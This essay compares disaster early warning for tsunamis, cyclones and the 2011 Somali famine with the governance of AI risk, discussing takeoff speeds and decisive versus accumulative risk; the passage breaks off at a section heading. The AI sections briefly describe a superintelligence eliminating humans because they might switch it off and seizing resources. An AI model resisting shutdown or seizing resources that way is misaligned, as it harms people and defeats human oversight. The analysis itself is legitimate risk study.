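# Governing AI Risk Under Fast and Slow Onset: Lessons from Disaster Early Warning

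## What onset speed means for disasters and for AI

Early warning means detecting a danger soon enough that people can still protect themselves from it. Over many decades, governments and aid agencies have built warning systems for tsunamis, cyclones, famines and droughts, with very uneven results. Legislatures and AI developers have recently begun to set up something similar for artificial intelligence, with tests of what a system can do, capability levels at which stricter safeguards apply, and duties to report incidents. How well early warning works depends a good deal on how fast the danger arrives. A coastal town with twenty minutes before a tsunami needs sirens and a practised route uphill. A district whose harvest has failed may have most of a year, and it needs someone with money and the authority to spend it before anyone starves.

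Disaster specialists call the start of a disaster its onset. *The Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction* (2017), the glossary of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), gives the standard definitions. A slow-onset disaster "emerges gradually over time", such as drought, sea-level rise or epidemic disease. A sudden-onset disaster follows a hazardous event that "emerges quickly or unexpectedly", such as an earthquake, a flash flood or a chemical explosion. The second definition accepts either speed or surprise, but the two don't always occur together. A cyclone does its damage in hours, though forecasters usually see it coming days ahead, while COVID-19 took months to spread and still surprised most governments. Defining onset by speed alone is clearer. A sudden-onset disaster is then one whose harm arrives within minutes to days, as in a tsunami. A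 slow-onset or creeping disaster is one whose harm builds over months or years with no clear starting moment, as in a famine.

### The warning chain and lead time

An early warning system includes measuring, forecasting, warning, deciding and acting. For a tsunami, seismometers and sea gauges take measurements, a warning centre estimates where and when the wave will land and sends out a warning, local officials order an evacuation, and people walk uphill. For a famine, field workers record rainfall, grain prices and children's weight, and analysts project hunger some months ahead. The analysts send a bulletin to governments and donors, who decide whether to pay for aid, and aid agencies then deliver food or cash.

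The chain fails if any link fails. If, as a hypothetical example, each of the five links works 90% of the time and failures are independent, the whole chain works 0.9⁵ of the time, or about 59%. Halving the failure rate of the forecast alone raises that only to 62%. Better science helps little when the main problem is with the person who has to sign the order.

Lead time is the time between a usable warning and the last point at which action can still prevent the harm. If grain needs four months to reach a village, it has to leave four months before hunger turns deadly, so a warning that comes six months ahead gives a lead time of only two months. An agency that can send cash within two weeks has a lead time of about five and a half months after the same warning. Lead time therefore depends on the responder as well as the forecaster, and a government can lengthen it by responding faster.

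In *Overcoming barriers to proactive response in slow-onset disasters*, Staupe-Delgado (2019) explains why these disasters often go unmanaged even though they are, in theory, easier to manage than sudden ones. Their effects spread over a wide area and so look milder than they are. They often fall outside the mandate of the agencies that handle disasters. Political and practical obstacles can also prevent a response even when the warning technology is good, as in Somalia, where eleven months of warnings came before the famine of 2011.

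### The speed of the hazard and the speed of the harm

A hazard is a threat such as a flood, a virus or failed rains. UNDRR's *Hazardous event* (2017) notes that a severe hazardous event can lead to a disaster in combination with other risk factors, so the hazard alone does not determine what happens to people. Drought, for example, very rarely leads to famine, though most people connect the two. The speed of the hazard can also differ from the speed of the harm. In Bangladesh in 1974, floods submerged large parts of the country, and the famine that followed killed at least 300,000 people, who starved over months. A slow hazard can also cause a sudden disaster, as when water weakens a dike for thirty years and then breaks through it in one night.

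The speed of a disaster affects the choices people face during it. Families in a famine often go hungry while they still own animals and seed, because eating these would ruin them for years and the rains may yet come. They have to decide without knowing whether the worst is still ahead, a choice that people in a collapsing building don't face. These families need to know whether help is coming before they sell their last cow, so a siren is not much use to them.

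### Whether a famine counts as a disaster

Scholars have disagreed for decades about whether slow harm belongs in the study of disasters. In an influential 1961 definition, Charles Fritz described a disaster as an event concentrated in time and space. In 1998, E. L. Quarantelli, one of the founders of disaster sociology, argued that the field should exclude famines, epidemics and droughts, which he saw as social problems involving chronic stress. He reasoned that such events lack the concentrated disruption of an earthquake, and that many well-established findings about how people and organisations behave in disasters do not seem to apply to them.

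The argument from concentration is weak, since the field already covers events as different as train crashes and hurricanes. The argument from behaviour is better, because if lessons from earthquakes mislead researchers about famines, it may be wise to study the two separately. But Quarantelli admitted that he was relying on informal observation. He also asked only whether famine research could help explain sudden disasters, not whether disaster research, with its knowledge of crisis management, could help with famine.

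James Lewis had attacked the distinction from the opposite side in 1988, arguing that all disasters are slow once one looks at the local conditions that made people susceptible. An earthquake takes seconds, but the badly built apartment blocks that kill people in it are the result of decades of lax inspection. This is hard to fault as an account of causes, but it is less help to somebody running a warning centre, who has to know whether there are minutes or months to act.

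Others have tried to broaden the definition of disaster while still distinguishing fast disruptions from slow ones. *Defining disasters in the new mobilities paradigm* (2016) keeps Quarantelli's distinction between acute and diffuse disruptions, because speed matters in social life, but places both under one broader concept of disaster. Hsu (2019), in *Must disasters be rapidly occurring?*, sees merit in limiting what counts as a disaster but argues for a typology that includes disasters that unfold at different speeds.

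The view that best withstands the objections is that sudden and slow disasters lie on a continuum. The slower a disaster is, the more people dispute whether it has begun, the more its detection depends on deliberate monitoring, and the less clear its beginning and end are. A tsunami is near the sudden end, a famine is near the slow end, and an epidemic is somewhere between and can shift. This view is compatible with Lewis's point about causes, and it keeps the useful part of Quarantelli's argument, that methods made for earthquakes may fail in a famine.

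How officials define a disaster can delay funding. In several countries, governments can legally release disaster money only after declaring an emergency. Officials who think of a disaster as a sudden event will wait for proof that one has happened. In a famine, that proof is a trailing indicator, a measure such as the death rate that rises only once the harm is under way.

Political scientists have met the same difficulty in studying crises. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, define a creeping crisis as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that evolves over time and space. Precursor events foreshadow it, attention to it comes and goes, and authorities address it only partly or inadequately. One of their examples is AIDS in the United States. People had been dying of the disease for years, but the Reagan administration began to treat the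 epidemic as a full-blown health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985.

In this account, the potential for damage and the attention people pay to it change separately. A government may treat a symptom successfully, after which attention fades while the underlying threat keeps growing. A crisis can also change pace, creeping at first, then erupting, then taking years to fade. Boin and colleagues classify crises by how fast they begin and end, using a grid from earlier work. The Cuban missile crisis began and ended fast. "Long shadow" crises start fast and end slowly, "cathartic" crises build slowly and end fast, and creeping crises are slow at both ends.

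The definition of a creeping crisis includes poor handling, so it excludes any slow threat that a government deals with early and well. This makes the claim that creeping crises go unanswered true partly by definition. To find out how often slow dangers go unanswered, and why, researchers have to define them only by the timing of the harm and include those that were handled well.

### How fast AI might take off

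AI takeoff is the transition from AI with roughly human ability to AI with far greater ability. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A fast takeoff would therefore happen on the timescale of a tsunami, and a moderate one roughly on that of a famine.

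Behind the three speeds stands a simple relation, which *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to the book's chapter on the subject, sets out:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If both stay constant, intelligence grows in a straight line. Bostrom expected growth to accelerate after what he called the crossover, the point at which most of the improvement comes from the AI itself. If effort then rises in proportion to the system's intelligence *I* while recalcitrance stays fixed, d*I*/d*t* = *kI*, and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance also falls in proportion to 1/*I*, d*I*/d*t* = *kI*², and intelligence goes to infinity at a finite date. No real system would do that, but the example shows how strongly growth depends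 on recalcitrance.

Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely and that a slow one remained possible. The reading guide concludes that his argument does not hold. The argument's most doubtful step is the assumption that AI will progress quickly enough to reach the crossover soon. More interest and money will certainly increase the effort on AI, but effort increases in many industries without any one project coming to rival the rest of the world as a source of its own improvement.

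A definition based on duration also needs a start and an end point, and people can disagree about both. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that requires neither. Takeoff is slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year. The world economy has recently grown at around 3% a year, which doubles it in a little over twenty years, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would involve much faster growth than anyone alive has seen.

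AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) compares the general form of this test with estimates of world output over the past twelve thousand years. Nearly every time output doubled, an earlier doubling had taken no more than four times as long. One apparent exception is the period between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in a thousand years but had never before doubled in four thousand years or less. The other is the period between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture, when output doubled in six thousand years with no earlier doubling on record that took twenty-four thousand years or less. Data for those millennia are sparse, so a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would have at best a couple of prehistoric precedents.

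The word "slow" now has two conflicting meanings. If the world economy doubles in four years and then doubles again in one, the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test but moderate on Bostrom's scale. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* points out that a "slow" takeoff can also be the faster one. If a smooth path and a path with a late jump reach the same level of AI on the same date, the smooth path is higher at every point before the jump. The post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead, because newcomers will otherwise think "slow" means more time. The researcher Tom Davidson avoids the adjectives and estimates how long it will take to get from AI that could do 20% of jobs to AI that could do all of them. His estimate covers only what AI is able to do, and employers may take much longer to put it to use.

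Christiano's test has a different weakness as a warning, because measured world output rises only after people have put AI to work and statisticians have counted the results. If AI brings some irreversible loss of control, that may happen before output has changed much. Output would then be a trailing indicator, like the death rate in a famine. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on Davidson's approach, distinguishes "capabilities takeoff speed", which is how quickly AI improves around and beyond the human level, from "impact takeoff speed", which is how quickly AI's effect on the world increases. This is close to the distinction between hazard and harm.

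### Decisive and accumulative risk

Most writing on the worst outcomes from AI has assumed that the harm would be sudden. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis, in which abrupt, large-scale events lead to human extinction or irreversible decline. In Bostrom's best-known illustration, a superintelligent system with the goal of making paperclips eliminates humans because they might switch it off and because their atoms are useful. Kasirzadeh contrasts the decisive hypothesis with an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions from AI build up and interact, and society loses its capacity to recover from shocks. Eventually, an event that society could once have withstood causes it to collapse.

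On the decisive path, a single superintelligent system causes the trouble. Its reach extends almost everywhere, and each gain in resources makes the next one easier. On the accumulative path, many ordinary AI systems each disrupt one part of the economy or politics, and these disruptions reinforce one another over years.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fabricated media have made public argument nearly impossible, household devices are vulnerable to criminals, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments cannot organise a recovery because they no longer trust each other and their citizens no longer trust them. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

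The scenario is a thought experiment, not an estimate of how likely such a chain of events is. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has survived the collapse of earlier civilisations, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic does show that a local shock can spread worldwide, but the world recovered from it, and the hypothesis requires a collapse with no recovery. Another objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. That seems right, but it also implies that monitoring, the first link of the warning chain, is still largely missing for this kind of danger. Gradual disempowerment is a related idea in which people lose influence step by step, without the need for a triggering event.

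### Capability speed and harm speed

How quickly AI improves is separate from how quickly it hurts people. Fast takeoff can bring either decisive or accumulative risk, and so can slow takeoff.

| | Harm arrives within minutes to days | Harm builds over months or years |
|---|---|---|
| **AI ability grows fast** | A system passes human ability within days and at once uses its advantage to seize resources | AI leaps ahead within months; employers and governments adopt it over the following decade, and livelihoods and public trust wear away |
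| **AI ability grows slowly** | Tools for cyberattack improve a little every year, until one attack blacks out several countries overnight | Manipulation, surveillance and job losses add up over decades |

AI capabilities can grow quickly but cause harm slowly, because companies first have to buy a system, connect it to something and rely on it. A jump in test scores would be obvious, but the damage would appear later, in wage statistics and court backlogs that no one had thought to connect with the jump. Most of the lead time would therefore come after the breakthrough. Agencies would have to spend that time monitoring how people use AI, since further capability tests would reveal little about the damage.

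The position is reversed when growth is slow and harm is sudden. As with the dike, the number of victims stays at or near zero for years, until an attack cuts the power. Because all the lead time comes before the first large attack, measures of harm are useless as a warning. The usable signals are tests of what the tools can do and some knowledge of how exposed the power grids are.

Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario combines slow and fast onset. Society's ability to recover erodes for well over a decade, and then a blackout happens in an instant. Boin and colleagues similarly describe crises that may creep and then erupt. A warning system built only for the blackout would miss the years of erosion that came before it.

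Decisions may have to be made quickly even in the cell with fast ability and slow harm, which looks the most forgiving of the four. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that accelerated AI progress would bring a run of large decisions, such as what rights digital beings should have, far faster than human institutions are built to handle. Harm from a bad decision might take a generation to appear, even though a legislature might have had only a few weeks to avoid it.

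## Tsunami and cyclone warning: acting within minutes to days

On 26 December 2004, a magnitude 9.1 earthquake ruptured more than 750 miles of undersea fault off northern Sumatra. It set off a tsunami that killed about 228,000 people around the Indian Ocean, more than any other tsunami on record. Seismologists detected the earthquake within minutes but had no channel for sending warnings to most of the coasts in the tsunami's path.

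### The Indian Ocean in 2004

The scientists best placed to help were in Hawaii, at the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center, run by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). NOAA (2004) published a preliminary timeline of the centre's response four days later and corrected parts of it in January. Eight minutes after the earthquake, signals from Australian stations set off the centre's alarm. At fifteen minutes, the staff told Pacific countries in a bulletin that they faced no threat. At an hour and five minutes, they raised the magnitude to 8.5 and mentioned a possible tsunami near the epicentre. They learned that there was a destructive tsunami only after two and a half hours, from internet news reports of deaths in Sri Lanka.

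The centre could detect the earthquake but not the wave, because it had no deep-ocean sensors in the Indian Ocean. In *Remembering the Indian Ocean tsunami twenty years later*, the geologist Lori Dengler (2024) recounts that the staff still recognised within a quarter of an hour that a major tsunami was possible. But the centre served 26 Pacific countries and had no arrangements with other countries around the Indian Ocean. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Across the Globe, a Warning Sounded*, Indonesia and Australia received the second bulletin because they belonged to the Pacific network, while India, Sri Lanka and the Maldives did not belong and received nothing.

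The waves reached the coast of Aceh, in northern Sumatra, within about half an hour, so no bulletin from Hawaii could have come in time. They took about two hours to reach Sri Lanka, where more than 30,000 people died, and eastern India. A warning fifteen minutes after the earthquake would have left people in both places more than an hour and a half, enough for most to walk off a beach, if someone in each capital had been on duty to receive it and able to alert the villages.

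Accounts differ on how much the centre helped East Africa. Senesac and Romano, in *The Indian Ocean Tsunami of 2004*, a history for the US National Weather Service, write that the centre's staff worked with the State Department to alert East African countries well ahead of the waves and may have saved thousands of lives. This looks too generous in the case of Somalia, where at least 142 people died. Dengler reports that the warning reached the Somali government nearly seven hours after the earthquake, during a civil war, and that the government had no way to contact its coast.

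The island of Simeulue, the inhabited place nearest the epicentre, did far better with no official warning. The first surge arrived eight minutes after the shaking began, and seven of more than 75,000 islanders died. In the village of Langi, 45-foot waves destroyed the buildings but killed no one. The islanders have an oral history of past tsunamis, and whenever an earthquake lasts a long time they pick up the children, put anyone who can't walk into a cart and go uphill, where they stay for days. The whole warning chain was in the village, since the earthquake was the signal and nobody had to wait for permission to leave.

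### From seismometer to siren

Tsunami warning is possible because earthquake waves travel through the Earth at several kilometres a second, much faster than tsunamis. In deep water a tsunami travels at about √(*gd*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *d* is the depth. At a depth of 4,000 metres, this is roughly 200 metres a second, or 710 kilometres an hour. A coast 2,800 kilometres away therefore has around four hours before the tsunami arrives, while a coast beside the fault has minutes.

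Japan's faults are often just offshore, so the country has designed its tsunami warning system for short lead times. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013) describes the steps. About 280 seismometers send data in real time, and computers estimate the earthquake's location and size. Simulating the tsunami at that point would take too long, so the system picks the closest match from a database of simulations run in advance. The database holds more than 100,000 simulated tsunamis, according to *First Results of the 2011 Off the Pacific Coast of Tohoku Earthquake* (2011). The match gives an expected wave height for each of 66 stretches of coast. The agency issues an advisory from 0.2 metres, a warning above one metre and a major warning above three. It aims to send the alert about three minutes after the earthquake, and broadcasters, mobile phone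 companies and town loudspeakers pass it on. The agency then revises its forecast using measurements of the actual wave from sea gauges and offshore buoys.

These heights are triggers, levels agreed in advance at which a specified action follows, so the duty officer doesn't have to judge whether 3.4 metres is serious enough to evacuate a city's waterfront.

In Japan, only the Meteorological Agency may issue tsunami warnings, but it can't order evacuations, which are the responsibility of each local government. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii advises other countries, and a notice at the top of its *TSUNAMI MESSAGE NUMBER 1* (2025) leaves the level of alert to national authorities. In Chile, the navy's oceanographic service assesses the threat and sends its assessment to the disaster agency, which warns the public. New Zealand's national emergency agency issues advisories, and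 local civil defence groups have delegated authority to evacuate particular areas if they think it necessary.

The Indian Ocean countries now have a version of this arrangement, which began operating at the end of 2006 and took over from the Hawaii centre. According to NOAA, national centres receive messages, assess the threat and issue warnings within a network led by Australia, India and Indonesia. NOAA also increased sixfold its stock of deep-ocean buoys, which relay readings by satellite from pressure sensors on the seabed. Yet seven deadly tsunamis have struck the region since the system opened, five of them in Indonesia, and the one on Sulawesi in 2018 was part of a disaster that killed more than 4,300 people. Almost all of Indonesia's tsunamis start close to shore. The system has given Sri Lanka the hour and a half of warning it lacked in 2004, but it has done much less for villages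 that a tsunami can reach in ten minutes. Dengler recommends that people there do as the people of Simeulue do.

### Japan in 2011: a fast warning that was too low

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off north-eastern Japan at 14:46. The Meteorological Agency issued a tsunami warning three minutes later, as planned. It forecast tsunami heights of six metres for Miyagi prefecture and three metres for Iwate and Fukushima. At 15:14 it raised the forecast to more than ten metres for Miyagi and six metres for Iwate and Fukushima, and at 15:30 to more than ten metres along a long stretch of coast. By then the largest waves had already struck parts of Iwate. Around 20,000 people died or went missing.

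The forecast was too low because the agency underestimated the earthquake's magnitude. To produce a forecast within three minutes, it used a quick scale based on seismic waves with periods of up to about five seconds. A giant earthquake releases much of its energy in slower waves, so this scale underestimates its magnitude. The first estimate was 7.9. Each unit of magnitude corresponds to about 32 times as much energy, so the earthquake released roughly 45 times as much energy as the estimate implied. The agency had a better method that takes fifteen minutes, but the shaking overwhelmed most of the instruments it needed. A GPS buoy ten kilometres off the port of Kamaishi finally showed the sea rising fast at about 15:10.

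The officials also had a reason not to doubt the 7.9 estimate, because research had wrongly led them to expect an earthquake of magnitude 7 to 8 in that area. Estimates that match expectations get less scrutiny.

A tsunami forecast of three metres is worse than no number for people who live behind a higher sea wall. The Japan Meteorological Agency concluded that its low forecasts may have led people to think the walls would protect them. It suspected that its early reports of observed waves, such as one of 0.2 metres, had the same effect. These reports were accurate but gave the impression of a minor event. In *Japan's Tsunami Warning System Drops Wave-Height Estimates*, Cyranoski quotes the head of the agency's earthquake and tsunami division, who said more bluntly that the mistaken forecast "led to a slow evacuation". It is not known how many of the people who died would otherwise have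 left sooner.

The agency changed its procedure in March 2013. When an earthquake appears to be magnitude 8 or more and the quick estimate may be too low, the agency now assumes the largest earthquake considered possible in that area. The first warning gives the forecast height as "Huge" or "High" instead of a number, and the headline may compare the tsunami with that of 2011. Numerical forecasts follow after about fifteen minutes. The agency also cut its height classes from eight to five and announces the top height of each class.

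| Alert level | Forecast height | Height announced | Word used while the size is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major tsunami warning | More than 10 m | Over 10 m | Huge |
| Major tsunami warning | 5 to 10 m | 10 m | Huge |
| Major tsunami warning | 3 to 5 m | 5 m | Huge |
| Tsunami warning | 1 to 3 m | 3 m | High |
| Tsunami advisory | 0.2 to 1 m | 1 m | None |

Similarly, while a major warning is in force and the early waves measured at the coast are no higher than a metre, the bulletin shows "Currently Observing" instead of a height.

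The first message has to be safe to act on by itself, because an earthquake often cuts the power and a household that hears the first message may never hear the second. Officials therefore decided against keeping the best available estimate in the first message and correcting it later. As a result, more warnings will turn out too high. The agency also installed new offshore buoys and 80 seismometers that very strong shaking doesn't overwhelm, so that it gets the numbers sooner. In November 2016 a magnitude 7.4 earthquake hit the same region. *Bitter lessons of Japan's 2011 tsunami put to use with latest quake* (Lies, 2016) describes residents evacuating well before much smaller waves arrived.

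### Kamchatka in July 2025

The largest test since then came on 29 July 2025 (30 July in Japan), when a magnitude 8.8 earthquake, the strongest anywhere since 2011, struck off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula. UNESCO's *29 July 2025 M8.8 Kamchatka Earthquake and Tsunami* (2025), a draft assessment based on answers from 30 of the 46 countries in the Pacific system, found that the Hawaii centre sent its first message within ten minutes and 23 more over 26 hours. Sixty-two percent of the countries reported taking action within half an hour of the official alert.

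The first magnitude estimate was again too low, at 8.0, which implied about a sixteenth of the true energy. First estimates were also about a full unit too low in 2004 and 2011, so this error is regular with the largest earthquakes and planners can allow for it. Scientists in New Zealand concluded from the first estimate that the country faced no threat, and the emergency agency announced this. When the estimate rose to 8.7 they reassessed, and within half an hour the agency had issued an advisory for beaches and boats. The reversal did little harm because the waves were still many hours away, a margin that Japan's coast did not have in 2011.

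The tsunami itself killed nobody. *A closer look at the Kamchatka tsunami* (Dengler, 2025) reports that one woman in Japan died when her car went over a cliff on the way to higher ground. Ten people in Hokkaido were injured while evacuating, and eleven others had heat exhaustion as temperatures passed 100 degrees Fahrenheit. Chile evacuated an estimated 1.4 million people from its coast, according to DW (2025), and then recorded waves of 60 centimetres in the north.

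Warning was only part of the reason for this. The highest water came ashore where nobody lives. The worst-hit town was Severo-Kurilsk in the Kuril Islands, where waves of 15 to 35 feet damaged the harbour and a fish plant. A tsunami in 1952 had destroyed the town and killed at least 4,000 people, many of whom ran outside during the earthquake and went home when the shaking stopped. The survivors rebuilt on higher ground, which protected residents in 2025 whether or not they heard a siren. The old site would have flooded, but nobody in the rebuilt town died.

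Japanese authorities told around two million people to evacuate, and PreventionWeb reports that Japan "evacuated over 1.9 million people", but Japan gave UNESCO a figure of 24,891. That would be little more than 1% of those told to go, though it probably leaves out people who went somewhere other than an official site.

For *Behavioral decision-making processes in tsunami evacuation following the Kamchatka Peninsula earthquake*, Ohtomo and Kimura surveyed 1,155 people who had been within four kilometres of the coast in the warning areas. During the lower-level advisory, 23% evacuated. During the full warning, 17% did, and 41% took no action. Many of that 41% said they had thought it would probably be fine this time.

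Hasegawa and Takabatake (2026), in *Evacuation Behavior in the Absence of Ground Shaking*, studied Shingu, a city 2,800 kilometres from the epicentre where people had felt nothing. Of 283 respondents, 18% evacuated. The rate was 31% among those who believed they were inside the tsunami flood zone and 11% among those who believed they were outside it. The wave measured half a metre, compared with a worst case of about 14 metres on the hazard map, so many who stayed were safe, though they couldn't have known that at the time. Official alerts prompted 81% of those who left. Forecasters issued the warning for Shingu at 09:40, and the city ordered an evacuation 71 minutes later, at 10:51. With a tsunami from a nearby fault, that delay would have used up all the lead time.

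### The Bangladesh Cyclone Preparedness Programme

A cyclone usually gives two or three days' notice. The main cause of death is the storm surge, the water that the wind and low pressure push ashore. On the flat delta of Bangladesh, a surge can run inland for miles, and there is no high ground for people to reach. People there need a strong raised building within walking distance and have to leave for it while the weather still looks tolerable.

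In November 1970 a cyclone killed between 300,000 and 500,000 people in what was then East Pakistan. By one estimate, about 90% of the people in the area knew a storm was coming, but only about 1% took refuge in a solid building. There were hardly any such buildings in the area.

The Red Cross set up the Cyclone Preparedness Programme in Bangladesh in 1972, and the government joined it the following year. The meteorological department sends its bulletins to the programme's headquarters in Dhaka, which passes them by radio to local offices and on to volunteer teams in the villages. The volunteers hoist one, two or three flags as the danger signal rises. At the higher signals, they also go from house to house with megaphones and hand sirens, and help the old and the sick reach a shelter. Each team covers one or two villages, and its members are neighbours of the people they warn, which matters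 when they have to tell people to leave their homes and livestock.

Four storms show how the death toll changed. The figures are rounded, and counts of shelters and wind speeds differ between agencies.

| Cyclone | Wind near landfall | Surge | Deaths in Bangladesh | Shelters | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhola, 1970 | About 220 km/h | 6–10 m | 300,000–500,000 | A few dozen | None |
| April 1991 | About 235 km/h | About 6 m | About 138,000 | A few hundred | About 20,000 |
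| Sidr, 2007 | 215–240 km/h | 5–6 m | About 3,400 | 2,000–4,000 | About 42,000 |
| Amphan, 2020 | About 155 km/h | 3–5 m | About 26 | Over 12,000, including schools | Over 55,000 |

The 1991 storm is evidence against crediting the volunteers alone. The programme was nearly twenty years old and gave warnings, but 138,000 people still died. The epidemiologist Caryn Bern and colleagues later surveyed 45 housing clusters that had held 1,123 people. About 22% of those who didn't reach a brick or concrete building died, while everyone who reached one survived. The sample wasn't random, but the gap is too large for that to explain it. Warnings were of little use to families with nowhere to go. Over the following years, the government and its donors built thousands of shelters, many of which also serve as schools.

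Sidr was about as strong as the 1991 cyclone but killed about a fortieth as many people. This was partly luck, because Sidr came ashore in the less crowded south-west, where the Sundarbans mangrove forest absorbed some of its force, and its surge didn't coincide with high tide as the 1991 surge had. Embankments, better roads and sturdier houses also helped. The drop in deaths from Sidr to Amphan is weaker evidence for the programme, because Amphan was weaker by the time it landed, and it landed in India, where it killed far more people than in Bangladesh. The popular comparison between half a million deaths in 1970 and a couple of dozen in 2020 therefore overstates the programme's effect.

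Cyclone Nargis, which struck Myanmar's Irrawaddy delta in May 2008, six months after Sidr, offers a better comparison. The delta is also low and crowded, and Indian forecasters had alerted Myanmar's authorities about two days ahead. But it had almost no shelters and no network of volunteers, and about 138,000 people died. The comparison is imperfect because Nargis took an unusual track over people with little experience of cyclones. Still, both deltas were poor and had similar forecast lead times, and Nargis killed about forty times as many people as Sidr. Warning, shelters and volunteers together probably account for most of the fall in Bangladesh's cyclone deaths between 1991 and 2007. Four storms are too few to work out how much each contributed, and the 1991 survey suggests that their effects multiply more than they add.

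### Decisions taken in advance

In the systems that worked, people made most of the hard decisions before the emergency. Written rules set the wave height or storm signal that triggers action. In Japan the official on duty issues the warning without asking a minister, and in Bangladesh a volunteer who hears the signal can start knocking on doors. Giving people this authority in advance means accepting that they will sometimes use it wrongly, and the same is true of emergency powers over AI.

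Where nobody has simplified the steps, paperwork delays warnings. During the Kamchatka tsunami, Kiribati's warning office received the first message, which had taken about ten minutes to produce, at 23:35 Universal Time. According to UNESCO, the office filled in an information form at 01:36, a watch form at 01:44 and a warning form at 02:30, and sent them to the disaster office. The disaster office posted a public warning at 04:09, more than four and a half hours after the first message arrived.

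Some countries also worry that they can't afford to evacuate for a false alarm. A regional insurer now pays Pacific island states as soon as a threat message covers their shores, provided they respond.

Practice makes the plan usable. Of sixteen countries that told UNESCO about their preparations, 88% had held tsunami exercises and 75% taught the subject in schools. Mexico runs four or five national drills a year. Only 35% of the countries asked about government support reported any for vertical evacuation, which means climbing a strong building where no hill is near. These figures come from countries that chose to answer, so preparedness across the Pacific is presumably lower.

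All this costs money, even during decades when it seems to do nothing. The United States founded its tsunami warning system in 1948, two years after a tsunami from Alaska killed more than 150 people in Hawaii. Between 1966 and 2004 the world had no earthquakes of the largest kind and no ocean-wide tsunamis. Dengler recalls presenting research at a geophysics conference in December 2004 to about thirty people, most of them friends. The deadliest tsunami of the previous five years had killed 54 people, so a finance ministry that judged the programme by recent deaths would have cut it. The Sumatra earthquake struck less than two weeks after the conference.

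### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

A system that has to act on the first three minutes of data will often warn of waves that never come. The Hawaii centre accepted this as a matter of policy, which Senesac and Romano describe as a preference to "overwarn" rather than "underwarn". The usual objection is that people who have evacuated for nothing will stay at home when the danger is real.

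Suppose, as a made-up example, that a cautious trigger catches 95% of dangerous tsunamis and a stricter one catches 80%, and that 60% of people obey warnings under the stricter rule. Then 48% of people in danger evacuate under the stricter rule (0.80 × 0.60). The cautious rule does better as long as compliance stays above about 51% (0.95 × 0.51 is also roughly 48%). Overwarning is therefore the right policy if false alarms lower compliance by a few percentage points, but not if they lower it by twenty.

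Most of the measurements come from American storms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes across the United States killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. Deaths were 12% to 29% higher where that share was one standard deviation higher. This is the best evidence for the effect because it is based on casualties rather than on what people say they would do.

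Surveys mostly suggest that false alarms do little to stop people from acting on later warnings. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter interviewed South Carolina residents after two hurricanes in 1996 had prompted evacuation orders but then missed the state, and found that the false alarms had little influence on their evacuation decisions. JungKyu Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that residents did not know how often their local tornado warnings were false, and that the actual rate did not predict whether they took shelter. In laboratory experiments by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants trusted a forecast less after many false alarms, but modestly reducing the false alarms made little difference, and telling participants the probability of the event helped more.

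These findings conflict less than they seem to. The false-alarm effect appears to be real and fairly small at ordinary error rates, but it can still lead to deaths where most warnings are false. Tornado warnings are also frequent and require only a few minutes in a basement. There is much less evidence from tsunamis. The survey can't show whether the Japanese who thought in July 2025 that it would probably be fine this time were remembering earlier warnings that came to little or were optimistic anyway.

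Everyone on Simeulue goes uphill after a long earthquake, which happens every two or three years, but before 2004 the last large tsunami had come in the early 1900s. By forecasting standards, that is a very high rate of false alarms. When Dengler asked the villagers of Langi why they kept going, they said every earthquake was a chance to practise. It helps that going uphill takes little effort and that everyone goes together.

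A miserable evacuation may discourage people from evacuating again more than a forecast that was too high. After the heat of July 2025, Japan's Cabinet Office surveyed the country's tsunami evacuation sites. Jiji Press' *60 Pct of Tsunami Evacuation Sites Have No Stockpiles* (2025) reported that about 60% of the sites, and about 80% of the outdoor ones, had no stockpiles. People who have spent a hot day outdoors without drinking water have good reason to hesitate at the next warning, even if the last one was accurate.

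## Somalia 2010–2011: eleven months of famine warnings

On 20 July 2011 the United Nations declared famine in two regions of southern Somalia, southern Bakool and Lower Shabelle. By then 3.7 million people, nearly half the country's population, were in crisis, according to the UN's *The UN declares famine in Somalia* (2011). Somalia had both monitoring and a channel for warnings, which the coasts of the Indian Ocean had lacked in 2004. It was one of the most frequently surveyed countries in the world, according to ENN, a nutrition network. Two services monitored it: the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government funds, and the Food Security and Nutrition Analysis Unit (FSNAU), part of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Bailey's *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (2012), a study for the London think tank Chatham House, counts 78 bulletins and more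 than 50 briefings to aid agencies and donors between August 2010 and the declaration.

### The warnings and the money

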